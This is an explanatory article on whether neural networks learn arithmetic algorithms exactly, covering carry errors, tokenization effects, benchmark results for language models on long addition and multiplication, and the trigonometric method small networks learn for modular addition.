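# Exact algorithmic generalization in neural networks and what arithmetic failures reveal

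## What it means to learn an algorithm exactly

Exact algorithmic generalization is a trained neural network's ability to give the correct output on every valid input of a task, including inputs longer than any in its training data. Researchers study it mostly through arithmetic. A network that answers thousands of sums correctly may have learned the rule of addition, or only something that gives the same answers as the rule on the sums tested.

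Take 147 + 255. The schoolbook column method starts at the right: 7 + 5 = 12, so write 2 and carry 1. Then 4 + 5 + 1 = 10, so write 0 and carry 1. Then 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, and the answer is 402. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, put the method into formulas. Number the columns from the right, starting at 0. Let $t_i$ be the sum of the digits in column $i$ and $c_i$ the carry into that column, with $c_0 = 0$. Then the answer digit $s_i$ and the next carry are

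$$s_i = (t_i + c_i) \bmod 10, \qquad c_{i+1} = \left\lfloor \frac{t_i + c_i}{10} \right\rfloor .$$

The first formula keeps the remainder after division by 10, and the second keeps the number of whole tens.

These two formulas cover infinitely many sums because they don't depend on the length of the numbers being added. Each column has two digits and a carry of 0 or 1, so there are 200 possible cases. In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) built a system in which a small model does arithmetic one column at a time. The system's addition table has 242 cases because a cell may also be blank. Nine sums of 4 to 1,024 digits used 202 of these cases.

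### A table, a set of heuristics, or the rule

A network could answer 147 + 255 from a memorised table of questions and answers. Such a table needs 10,000 entries for numbers from 0 to 99 and 10 billion for five-digit numbers. In *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) trained a small network on 1.8 million five-digit sums and found low error on the rest, which a table of whole sums cannot explain.

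A lookup table for parts of a sum is harder to rule out. Zaremba and Sutskever (*Learning to Execute*, 2014) pointed out that a network could memorise all sums of two-digit numbers and apply them block by block, or add each column and ignore the carries. Either method gives the right answer whenever no carry passes from one block or column to the next. Their network reached 99% accuracy on nine-digit sums when it was given the correct earlier digits as it predicted each new one, and they wrote that they did not know how far it was from the real algorithm.

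Another possibility is that a network uses heuristics, simple internal rules that favour the right answer on many inputs without amounting to a complete procedure. Baeumel and colleagues describe one that estimates each carry from the next column alone. For 147 + 293, the tens column totals 13, so a carry into the hundreds is certain. For 147 + 255, it totals 9, so the carry depends on the units and can only be guessed from the tens. They calculate that this heuristic gets the first digit right 97.4% of the time, treating the 19 possible column totals as equally likely. With random digits, a total of 9 occurs one time in ten, so 95% is a better estimate. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined the internals of four language models and found many narrow rules working at once, which they called a "bag of heuristics". One unit, for example, becomes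 active on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and so adds a little weight to 158 as the answer to 226 − 68.

Finally, the network may have learned the rule itself, which can be any procedure that is right on every input, not just the schoolbook one. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, studied small, highly accurate networks and derived from them an exact method that runs from left to right. It marks each column as certain to carry (a total of 10 or more), certain not to carry (8 or less) or uncertain (9). An uncertain column takes its value from the nearest column to its right that is not uncertain, whereas the one-column heuristic guesses when it reaches an uncertain column.

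A lookup table, a heuristic and the column method can all score 100% on a test of two-digit sums. The table needs 10,000 entries. The heuristic works out each carry from the six columns to its right and guesses when each of the six totals 9, which can't happen with two-digit numbers because they have too few columns. The table has no entries for three-digit sums, but the heuristic keeps working on much longer ones. In a thousand random twenty-digit sums, the chance of finding even one run of columns totaling 9 that could cause an error is under 2%.

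Something very similar happened with the Neural GPU, a network that applies the same layers once for each symbol in its input. *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU* (Price, Zaremba and Sutskever, 2016) describes trained versions that correctly answered more than 99% of random sums much longer than those in training. Even one wrong digit in a 100-digit answer counted as a failure. In random binary sums, a carry runs for $k$ places with probability $2^{-k}$, so carries of more than 20 places almost never appear. The networks typically failed on carries longer than about 20 places. In decimal, most stopped working reliably after six. Networks trained on 20-digit numbers with long carries could usually handle a carry of 20 places but not one of 30.

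### Statistical and exact success

György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Statistical Learning*, set out the two standards of success that these cases pull apart. Write $x$ for an input, such as "147 + 255 =", $y$ for its correct answer, and $\theta$ for the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The loss $\ell((x,y),\theta)$ measures how bad the network's answer is. The simplest choice is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Let $\mu$ be the probability distribution that the questions come from. Statistical success means a small expected loss,

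$$L_\mu(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mu}\big[\ell((x,y),\theta)\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over questions drawn from $\mu$. With the 0-or-1 loss this is the probability of a wrong answer to a random question, and testers estimate it from the share of errors in a sample.

Exact success replaces the average with the worst case. In arithmetic, where each input $x$ has a single correct answer $f(x)$, the quantity to minimise is

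$$L^*(\theta) = \sup_{x\in\mathcal{X}} \ell\big((x,f(x)),\theta\big).$$

Here $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of all valid inputs, and $\sup$, the supremum, is the smallest number that no loss exceeds (the counterpart of a maximum when the set may be infinite). With the 0-or-1 loss, $L^*$ is 0 if the network is right on every input and 1 if it is wrong on even one. The formula contains no distribution over inputs, but requiring $L^* = 0$ is equivalent to requiring zero average loss under every distribution, because if the network gets any input wrong, some distribution puts all its weight on that input.

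Exactness is relative to $\mathcal{X}$. If $\mathcal{X}$ contains all sums of up to five digits, it is finite, and someone could in principle check every member. If it contains sums of any length, exactness includes length generalization, which means staying correct on inputs longer than those in training. Exactness also requires a right answer that exists independently of the data, as it does for addition. György and colleagues note that in image recognition, the data alone define what is correct.

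A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, so the useful measure is exact-match accuracy, the share of answers in which every digit is right. Accuracy on individual symbols can be much higher. In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) trained networks that convert into readable Python code. Their best baseline program for addition got 75.12% of individual output symbols right but 2.73% of complete answers.

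Even perfect exact-match accuracy on a sample can be misleading. Another of their programs, which was meant to label each item in a list with the number of times it occurs, scored 100% on its sampled test but failed on a list of seven 4s because the largest count it could output was six. When Lee and colleagues ran a related model on all 335,922 lists in the permitted range, it was wrong on 42. A test of 1,000 lists drawn uniformly at random from that range would miss all 42 about 88% of the time.

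The best language models now get nearly perfect scores on such tests. In Mohsenvand's comparison, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol answered 217 of 220 long sums and products correctly. Its three errors, on sums of 300 and 1,000 digits, were complete answers that looked just like correct ones. Even a perfect score would have been consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with an error rate of up to about 1.4% on questions of the same kind. Sketchpad did answer all 220 correctly, but the claim that it is exact is based on a check of every case in its tables.

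A low average error may be enough for someone whose questions resemble the test. György and colleagues want a stricter standard for systems that must reason reliably on whatever people ask, and argue that good average performance does not ensure such reliability. Some rules, such as "at least" and "greater than", differ on so few inputs that random examples rarely distinguish them.

### How a transformer processes a sum

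The transformer, the network design behind current language models, takes in "147 + 255 =" as a sequence of tokens, the units of text it reads and writes. A token may be a single digit or, in some models, a group of up to three digits. The model converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two main parts. Attention gives each position a weighted mixture of information from other positions, and it is the only part that moves information between positions. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) then transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the final position to score every token in its vocabulary, and in the simplest setting it outputs the token with the highest score. Each run through the layers, called a forward pass, produces one token, which the model adds to the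 sequence before the next pass.

Quirke and Barez traced how a transformer with one layer and three attention heads (attention units that work in parallel) adds five-digit numbers. To produce the thousands digit of the sum, one head brings in the two thousands digits, the other two heads bring in the hundreds and tens digits, and the MLP combines the results. No head brings in the units digits. The network did well on sums like 45 + 55 but badly on sums like 445 + 555, where a carry from the units has to pass through the tens and hundreds to reach the thousands.

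The difficulty comes from the order in which the digits are written. A person adding 147 and 255 on paper writes the 4 in 402 last, after working out all the carries, but a transformer that answers directly writes it first. That 4 is correct only because 7 + 5 exceeds 9, so the model has to resolve the whole chain of carries by the end of the pass that produces the first digit. The number of layers is fixed, so a pass can perform only a fixed number of successive operations, however long the chain is.

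### Four separate questions

Saying that a network "can add" may mean that it can represent the algorithm, that training finds the algorithm, that the network executes it without errors, or that someone can show it is correct. Lee and colleagues distinguish the first, second and fourth of these as expressivity, trainability and verifiability. Reliable execution should be treated as a separate property too.

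A network can represent an algorithm if some setting of its parameters computes it, but training may not find that setting. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) give an example from outside arithmetic in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, where the task is to decide which points of a network diagram are joined by some path. They proved that a simplified transformer with $L$ layers can solve this task whenever the shortest path between any two connected points has at most $3^L$ links, so two layers are enough for nine links. Yet ordinary two-layer transformers trained on random diagrams of 20 points were almost perfect on new random diagrams and close to zero on two separate chains of ten points, where the ends of each chain are exactly nine links apart. In the simplified model, the analysis attributes the failure to a shortcut that counts how many links each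 point has. The training data caused the failure, since training only on diagrams within the network's path-length limit led it to learn the real algorithm.

A model can have the right procedure and still fail to carry it out. In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026) gave 15 language models a complete list of simple arithmetic steps and asked for the final value. Average accuracy fell from 63% with 5 steps to 20% with 95, though some of the failures were missing answers. Even a process with a 1 in 1,000 chance of error at each step completes 1,000 steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time. Hardware and number formats can also introduce errors. In an early version of Sketchpad, Mohsenvand found that storing the model's numbers in 4 bits sometimes moved the correct token from 9.4 points ahead to 8.9 points behind.

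Even when a network is correct, proving it may be hard. The most direct method is to test every possible input. After Lee and colleagues added examples with larger counts to the training data, five retrained counting models passed all 335,922 inputs. This shows that the models are correct for lists of up to seven items, but not for longer ones. Another method is to prove correctness without testing every input. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) proves minimum accuracies for one-layer transformers that pick the largest of several numbers, using knowledge of their internal workings to shorten the proofs. In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) extracted small step-by-step controllers from trained networks and proved that these controllers perform arithmetic correctly at every length. Their proof for the networks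 themselves needs further assumptions, which they support with experiments.

### Why arithmetic is a good test

Papazov and colleagues call arithmetic the "canonical testbed" for learning algorithms. A sum has one right answer, which any computer can supply, so grading needs no judgement. Researchers can adjust the difficulty by changing the length of the numbers. Zaremba and Sutskever turned to addition because they could not tell whether 50% accuracy at predicting the output of computer programs was impressive, whereas everyone has a sense of how hard it is to add two nine-digit numbers.

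The correct procedure is also known, so researchers can predict where an imitation of it is likely to fail, whereas in most other tasks nobody could list the hardest cases in advance. Quirke and colleagues found that their early networks failed on long chains of carries, so they added more of them to the training data. Most of the resulting models made fewer than ten errors in a million questions, and they could solve sums such as 5555555555 + 4444444448, in which a carry from the units runs through every column.

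Arithmetic in neural networks is of interest even though calculators do sums better. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) uses addition to look for weaknesses that may also appear in other tasks. One application György and colleagues mention is working out an insurance payout from the terms of a policy. Rules fix the right answer there too, but they are written in ordinary language, and no single number determines how hard the problem is.

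## Where current models go wrong in addition and multiplication

In February 2026, Bie and colleagues at Google tested how well commercial language models add long numbers. They drew 100 pairs of random numbers for each length from 1 to 100 digits, 10,000 pairs in all, and asked each model: "What is A + B? Write just the answer." The models were Claude Opus 4.1 from Anthropic, GPT-4o and GPT-5 from OpenAI, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 3 27B from Google, all released in 2024 or 2025. The group also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with the ability to run code, which did much better.

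The grading program was lenient. It removed commas, picked out the string of digits closest to the correct sum, and accepted the reply if that string matched the sum exactly. If the true sum was 1234, the reply "Maybe the answer is 1234, but really it is 9999" counted as correct.

Without code, every model's accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew, and most models already made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits. Models sometimes did better on longer numbers than on shorter ones. Chance explains part of this, because a score from 100 sums has a standard error of up to five percentage points.

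GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are reasoning models, which can work through hidden steps before they reply, even when the prompt asks for only the answer. The scores may therefore mix answers given immediately with answers reached by hidden reasoning.

### Misaligned operands and close carries

Most of the wrong answers fit one of two patterns. In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers as if one of them started in the wrong column. For example, 555,555 + 123,456 = 679,011, but shifting the first number one place to the left gives 5,555,550 + 123,456 = 5,679,006. Bie and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if its first six digits matched the sum for some shift of up to ten places in either direction, so any answer beginning 567900 would count. They compared only six digits because models tend to make further errors later in the answer. An unrelated answer would match by chance about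 0.002% of the time.

The other pattern involves close carries, which are columns whose total, including any carry coming in, is 9 or 10. An error of one in such a column can change whether a carry occurs. In 147 + 255, the tens column totals 10, and a model that misses the resulting carry begins its answer with 3 instead of 4. In 10 + 19, the units column totals 9, and a model that carries anyway writes 39 instead of 29. Bie and colleagues identified these errors by checking whether the first wrong digit from the left was one too small when the column to its right totaled 10, or one too large when that column totaled 9. A random wrong digit would meet this test only about 2% of the time.

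| Model | Errors that fit either pattern | Usual shift when misaligned | Digits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% | 3 places | up to 3 |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | 3 places | up to 3 |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% | either direction | up to 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4% | 1 place | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% | 1 place | 1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.6% | 1 place | 1 |

Close carries account for most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, while misalignment accounts for most of GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's. More than a third of GPT-5's errors fit neither pattern. Some models also produced runaway answers, which were at least 50% longer than the correct answer and sometimes thousands of digits long. These percentages describe only what the wrong answers look like, so they do not establish that the models lined up columns and carried digits as a person would.

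In sums of 40 to 80 digits, answers with a close-carry error usually had only a few wrong digits, while misaligned answers usually had many.

### How tokens group the digits

GPT-5 was significantly more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three. Its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, splits a number into groups of three digits starting from the left, so any other length leaves a shorter group at the end. A ten-digit number, for example, becomes three full groups and a single digit.

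Bie and colleagues found the same three-digit cycle in the misalignment errors of GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1. Anthropic does not publish its tokenizer, but the token counts its API returns rise by one for every three digits. The Gemini and Gemma models, which appear to read one digit per token, showed no such cycle. For every model except GPT-5, the usual shift in a misaligned sum was exactly one token, or three places for the models with three-digit tokens and one place for the others.

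The models that use single-digit tokens made more misalignment errors overall than the others. Bie and colleagues suggest that longer tokens may help keep numbers aligned, and that mixing tokens of different lengths undoes part of the benefit. The models also differ in many other ways, so this comparison cannot show whether token length caused the difference in errors.

An earlier experiment changed how digits were grouped while keeping the model the same. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, tested the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on sums of seven- to nine-digit numbers, with eight solved examples in the prompt and no written working. By default, the tokenizer splits 8302080 into 830, 208 and 0. Writing the number as 8,302,080 makes it split into 8, 302 and 080, so the groups line up from the right, as place values do. With commas, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from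 75.6% to 97.8% and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%. Other separators, such as spaces or # signs, worked about as well. Adding extra tokens without changing the grouping did not help, so the gain did not come from the extra computation that more tokens allow.

When numbers were written without commas, GPT-3.5 did worst on problems where the answer had more digits than either operand, with an accuracy of 8.25%. In 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536, the first token of the answer, 118, is in units of 100,000, while the first tokens of the operands, 830 and 352, are in units of 10,000. In nearly all the wrong answers, the first three digits were right and the fourth was wrong.

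With or without commas, almost all the remaining errors were off by one, and nearly all of these were in the last digit of a token, which receives any carry from the next token. The total number of carries in a sum had no clear effect on accuracy. This is compatible with the later finding that close carries cause many errors, because Singh and Strouse did not count close carries separately.

When the examples in the prompt showed GPT-3.5 how to rewrite the problem with commas before answering, it did nearly as well as when the question already had commas.

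### If each close carry fails independently

Close-carry errors are local, which suggests a simple model of how accuracy falls with length. Suppose that a language model gets every column right except for close carries, and gets each close carry wrong with the same probability $p$, regardless of what happened in the other columns. It passes the first close carry with probability $1-p$, the first two with probability $(1-p)^2$, and all $n$ of them with probability

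$$\text{accuracy} = (1-p)^n .$$

The number of close carries in a random sum follows from the digits. Two random digits add up to 9 with probability 0.10, to 8 with probability 0.09 and to 10 with probability 0.09. A carry comes into a typical column half the time. The total is therefore 9 with probability

$$\tfrac12 (0.10) + \tfrac12 (0.09) = 0.095,$$

where the first term covers digits that make 9 with no carry coming in, and the second covers digits that make 8 with a carry. The probability of a total of 10 is the same, so about 19% of columns are close carries.

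A 50-digit sum has about 9.5 close carries on average. If a model gets 1 close carry in 100 wrong, its expected accuracy is about $0.99^{9.5}$, or 91%. If it gets 5 in 100 wrong, its expected accuracy is 61%. To reach 99%, the model must get no more than about 1 close carry in 1,000 wrong. At 100 digits there are about 19 close carries, and an error rate of 1 in 100 lowers accuracy to 83%.

Bie and colleagues tested whether errors at different close carries are independent, using sums with exactly 15 close carries, which are typically about 75 digits long. They kept only the answers that were correct or contained a close-carry error. For each language model, they chose $p$, the probability of an error at each close carry, to match the model's overall error rate. If the errors are independent, the probability of getting the first $i$ close carries right and then failing on the next is $p(1-p)^i$.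 The observed positions of the first error were often close to this prediction, especially for Gemma 3 27B.

The formula fits worst at the right-hand end of the sum, where several models were less likely to fail on the last close carry than it predicts. Models were also generally more accurate on the lowest digits. The formula leaves out misaligned and runaway answers, so it can't describe the total accuracy of GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors were mostly misalignments. Because the test used only sums with 15 close carries, it doesn't show whether $p$ stays the same as numbers get longer.

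### Noise near the carry threshold

Giving every close carry the same risk is a simplification. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, proposed that the risk depends on how near the digits to the right come to the point where a carry begins. Using the column sums $t_i$ defined earlier, they describe the pressure to carry into column $i$ by a quantity they call the carry potential:

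$$\Phi_i = \frac{t_{i-1}}{10} + \frac{t_{i-2}}{100} + \cdots + \frac{t_0}{10^i}.$$

The true carry is the carry potential $\Phi_i$ rounded down to a whole number. For the hundreds column of 147 + 255, the carry potential is 0.9 + 0.12 = 1.02, so the carry is 1. For the same column of 147 + 293, the carry potential is 1.3 + 0.10 = 1.40, so the carry is also 1.

In Wen and colleagues' "noisy quantization model", the network estimates $\Phi_i$ with a normally distributed error, with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, and then rounds the estimate down. Mistakes should then be common when $\Phi_i is close to a whole number and rare halfway between two, so a graph of the error rate should look like a row of bathtubs. Wen and colleagues found this shape when Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, added 10,000 sets of three ten-digit numbers. The best fit had $\sigma \approx 0.05$, and the curve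 accounted for 80% of the variation in the rate of off-by-one errors.

When only two numbers are added, a column total of 9 or 10 is equivalent to a carry potential between 0.9 and 1.1 in the next column. The close carries that Bie and colleagues identified are therefore the cases where noise matters most. Under the noise model, these carries fail more often the closer the potential is to 1. With $\sigma = 0.05$, the carry into the hundreds fails about 34% of the time in 147 + 255, where the potential is 1.02, about 4% of the time in 153 + 256, where it is 1.09, and almost never in 147 + 293, where it is 1.40. These percentages only illustrate the formula, since the noise level comes from one small model adding three numbers at a time.

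### Multiplication answered at once

Even short multiplication problems take many steps. Multiplying two three-digit numbers by the schoolbook method requires computing nine single-digit products, then adding the partial products (the results of multiplying one number by each digit of the other).

*Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (Sato, 2026) measures a model's "zero-error horizon", the largest $n$ for which the model correctly answers every problem of size up to $n$. For multiplication, the size is the larger of the two numbers. In January 2026, GPT-5.2, asked for only the integer and given no tools, correctly answered all 15,876 products of two numbers from 1 to 126. It then gave 10,314 for 127 × 82 instead of 10,414. Adding the partial products 254 and 10,160 without carrying from the tens to the hundreds gives the same wrong answer, though the answer alone can't show that the model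 did this.

The horizon can distinguish models that have the same average accuracy. Two models in Alibaba's older Qwen2.5 family, with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters, both got 98.6% of products up to 99 × 99 right, but their horizons were 33 and 42. The horizon is also unstable because it depends on a single mistake. For the 14-billion-parameter version, it ranged from 26 to 43 across five wordings of the question.

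In *Close enough?* (October 2026), Bolton, Tilaye and Day asked whether noise near the carry threshold also explains errors in multiplication. They gave five small models 16,991 problems, from single digits up to three digits by four, and limited replies to ten tokens, which left almost no room for working. Accuracy ranged from 25.0% for Llama-3.2-3B to 60.8% for Qwen3.5-0.8B, and generally fell as the number of columns with a carry rose.

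The noise model did not fit Qwen3.5-2B's error rates on two-digit multiplication. Its best fit had an $R^2$ of −1.74, so it predicted the error rates worse than their average would have. One likely reason is that carries are much larger in multiplication than in addition. The carry potential stays below 3 when three numbers are added, but reaches 17 in 99 × 99.

Qwen3.5-2B's errors followed a different pattern. When it got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit had the same parity (odd or even) as the correct one in 92.7% of 3,542 cases, compared with about 44% expected from guessing. For 47 × 36 = 1,692, a wrong tens digit would typically be 7 or 5, not 8. Missing a single carry changes a digit by one, and therefore its parity, so missed single carries can't be the main cause of these errors. In the ten-thousands and hundred-thousands columns, however, 64% and 85% of wrong digits, respectively,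 were off by one.

Bolton and colleagues suggest that the model tracks a digit's parity more reliably than its exact value, which would fit other evidence that language models represent numbers with repeating patterns. They did not examine the models' internals to test this. The effect was weaker in two other Qwen models, at 69.5% and 67.9%, and absent in Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-4-E2B. Those last two got most problems wrong, so their low accuracy may have hidden the effect.

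### The same product as text, image or sound

A model that receives a multiplication problem as a picture could fail because it misreads the numbers or because it miscalculates. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak, 2026) separates these causes by presenting the same 10,000 problems as text, images and, where the model allowed it, audio. Some problems also appeared in number words. When tested only on reading or hearing the numbers, the models were more than 99% accurate in every format, so most of their multiplication errors came from miscalculating.

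A study released in April 2026 measured the difficulty of a multiplication problem by its arithmetic load, the total number of digits in both operands multiplied by the number of nonzero digits. The load of 47 × 36 is 4 × 4 = 16. Two four-digit numbers without zeros have a load of 64, and two five-digit numbers without zeros have a load of 100. With ordinary numerals, predicted accuracy dropped to 50% at a load of 53 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o, 69 for GPT-5.4, 70 for Grok 4.20 and 74 for Qwen3-VL-235B. Most models therefore failed about half the time at around four digits by four digits.

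The format made little difference to Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose threshold stayed between 52 and 55 even for audio. Some other models did worse on images of number words, which lowered GPT-5.4's threshold to 61 and Grok 4.20's to 51.

Balter and colleagues start from the same assumption as the model for close carries, that errors are independent. If each elementary operation fails with probability $p$, a problem with $N$ operations is solved correctly with probability $(1-p)^N$. But the S-shaped curves they fitted fall much more suddenly than this formula predicts. GPT-5.4's curve gives an accuracy of 99.5% for two three-digit numbers without zeros, 68% for two four-digit numbers and under 1% for two five-digit numbers. If errors were independent and the number of operations rose in proportion to the load, 99.5% at three digits would imply about 99% at four. These figures come from the fitted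 curve, not the raw scores, and any S-shaped curve has a steep middle, but a fixed error rate per operation would not make accuracy fall from nearly perfect to nearly zero as the numbers grow from three digits to five.

The researchers also tried to teach two Qwen3-VL models to multiply by training small sets of additional weights, each on one of three methods: column multiplication, splitting one number by place value, or rounding a number and then correcting the result. In 432 comparisons for each model, the training corrected 1 wrong answer and made 113 right answers wrong in the smaller model, and corrected 4 and made 117 wrong in the larger. Among the wrong answers, they found 20 that left out a partial product and none that dropped a carry. Training on the general layout of worked solutions, without any particular method, also did harm, so the methods themselves may not be the cause.

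Gemini 3.1 Pro behaved differently from all the other models. It made no mistakes up to a load of 100 and began to fail only at about 360, on problems such as 1,632,178,320 × 5,683,473,970. It also used at least ten times as many output tokens as the others and took over an hour per format, while they took minutes. Its score is therefore better compared with those of models that reason at length.

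### Scores with reasoning in October 2026

The newest scores come from the comparison Mohsenvand ran on 31 October 2026 with reasoning set to high. Each model could use up to 32,768 tokens per problem, including its reasoning. The test had 20 sums at each of five lengths, from 10 to 1,000 digits, and 20 products at each of six lengths, from 2 to 20 digits per number. The table gives the number of correct answers out of 20 for the hardest groups. The last five models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters.

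| Model | 100-digit sums | 300-digit sums | 1,000-digit sums | 20-digit products | All 220 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 18 | 19 | 20 | 217 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 19 | 17 | 20 | 216 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 18 | 9 | 20 | 207 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19 | 18 | 2 | 20 | 199 |
| Mistral-Large-4 | 14 | 7 | 0 | 7 | 168 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17 | 6 | 0 | 5 | 156 |
| GLM-5.3 | 11 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 152 |
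| gpt-oss-120b | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 149 |

The top three models got every sum of up to 100 digits right, which covers all the lengths in the February study. They also got every product right. Multiplying two random 20-digit numbers has an arithmetic load of roughly 1,450, about four times the load at which Gemini 3.1 Pro began to fail. *LLM Mental Math* (2025), an informal test, had similar results. In its June 2026 update, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each answered all 35 multiplications correctly, including products of two nine-digit numbers, which no model had managed in May 2025. The reasoning settings used in that test are unknown.

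These results don't measure what the newest models can do in a single pass. They also don't show how much of the improvement since February comes from better models and how much from longer reasoning, because both changed, along with the prompt. Each model attempted each problem once, so differences of a few points between models may be due to chance.

In the October comparison, most of the open-weight models' errors, and 9 of Gemini 4 Argon's 13, occurred because the model ran out of tokens before finishing. Gemma 4 31B was an exception, since 46 of its 64 errors were complete but wrong answers. The errors of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were also complete answers, and they differed from the correct sum in 1 to 637 digits. A single wrong digit could come from a missed carry, while 637 wrong digits look more like the result of a misalignment or a skipped digit, but Mohsenvand did not sort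 the errors by type.

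## How small networks learn modular addition

Modular addition adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after dividing by a fixed number $p$, called the modulus. On a clock, where $p = 12$, 10 + 3 = 13 leaves a remainder of 1, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. Ordinary column addition uses the same operation, because each digit of the answer is a column total modulo 10, but the modular task has no columns or carries. Its inputs are whole numbers from 0 to $p-1$, so there are only $p^2$ possible questions, and researchers often use it to work out what a small trained network computes.

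### Grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a two-layer transformer with about 400,000 parameters on tables of operations such as addition and division modulo 97. Each number was a single token with no digits, so the input did not show that 5 lies between 4 and 6. They trained the network on a random share of each table and tested whether it could fill in the rest.

In one run, the network trained on half of the table for division. It answered nearly all of the training questions correctly within 1,000 steps. For roughly the first 100,000 steps it behaved like a memorised table, doing almost no better than guessing on the other half. It needed close to a million steps to become nearly perfect on that half. Power and colleagues named this late improvement grokking.

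The delay depends strongly on the amount of training data. On a harder task, combining rearrangements of five objects, Power and colleagues found that when the network trained on 25–30% of the table, removing another 1% of the data lengthened the median delay by 40–50%. Weight decay, a common technique that shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step, more than halved the data needed compared with most other techniques they tried. The network never generalized on some operations, such as $x^3 + xy^2 + y$ modulo 97, where it only memorized its training questions even when these made up 95% of the table.

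### The algorithm inside the network

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found that such a network, once it generalizes, places numbers on circles and adds them by rotation. Their main network was a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 MLP units. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 pairs for $p = 113$, and it generalized after about 10,000 passes through the training data.

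The network first converts each input into sines and cosines. For a whole number $k$, called the frequency, let $w_k = 2\pi k/p$, where $p$ is the modulus. The number $a$ becomes the point $(\cos w_k a, \sin w_k a)$, which lies $k \times a$ steps around a circle divided into $p$ equal steps. The number $b$ becomes a point on the same circle.

Next, the attention and MLP layers combine the two points. If $A = w_k a$ and $B = w_k b$ are the angles of the two points, the identities they use are

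$$\cos(A+B) = \cos A\cos B - \sin A\sin B, \qquad \sin(A+B) = \sin A\cos B + \cos A\sin B.$$

The result is the point for $a+b$. Taking the remainder needs no extra step, because a full turn leads back to the same point.

Finally, the network compares this point with the point for each candidate answer $c$. If $C = w_k c$ is the candidate's angle, a third identity, $\cos(A+B-C) = \cos(A+B)\cos C + \sin(A+B)\sin C$, gives a value that is largest when the two points coincide. Adding these values over the frequencies in use gives the score

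$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}\right),$$

and the candidate with the highest score is the answer. In a trained network, each frequency also has its own weight.

For 5 + 4 modulo 7 with $k = 1$, each step is 360/7, or about 51.4, degrees, so 5 is at 257.1 degrees and 4 is at 205.7. Their sum is 462.9 degrees, one full turn plus 102.9 degrees, which is the position of 2. The identities give the same point from the sines and cosines: $(-0.22)(-0.90) - (-0.97)(-0.43) \approx -0.22$, which is the cosine of 102.9 degrees. The table shows the score of every candidate for the three distinct frequencies when $p = 7$.

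| Candidate $c$ | $k=1$ | $k=2$ | $k=3$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **3.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

The main network for $p = 113$ used five of the 56 available frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The score formula, with a fitted weight for each frequency, accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the real scores with the formula's, the error on unseen pairs fell to about a fifth of its previous value, so the part the formula leaves out was slightly harmful. Removing any one of the five frequencies made the network much worse, while removing the others did not hurt it. Four more training runs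 with different random starting weights produced the same algorithm with three or four frequencies, which differed from run to run.

A very different kind of network can learn the same method. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator to draw the letter that stands for the sum of two other letters. It also grokked, and its internal activations followed the same trigonometric identities.

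### Why several frequencies help

A single frequency is enough in principle, because for a prime $p$ the cosine equals 1 only at the right answer, whichever nonzero frequency $k$ the network uses. But with $p = 113$ and $k = 1$, the candidates on either side of the right answer score $\cos(2\pi/113) \approx 0.9985$, only about 0.0015 less. Another frequency leaves this margin the same and only changes which candidates come closest. With $k = 14$, they are 8 places from the right answer, because 14 × 8 = 112, one step short of a full turn.

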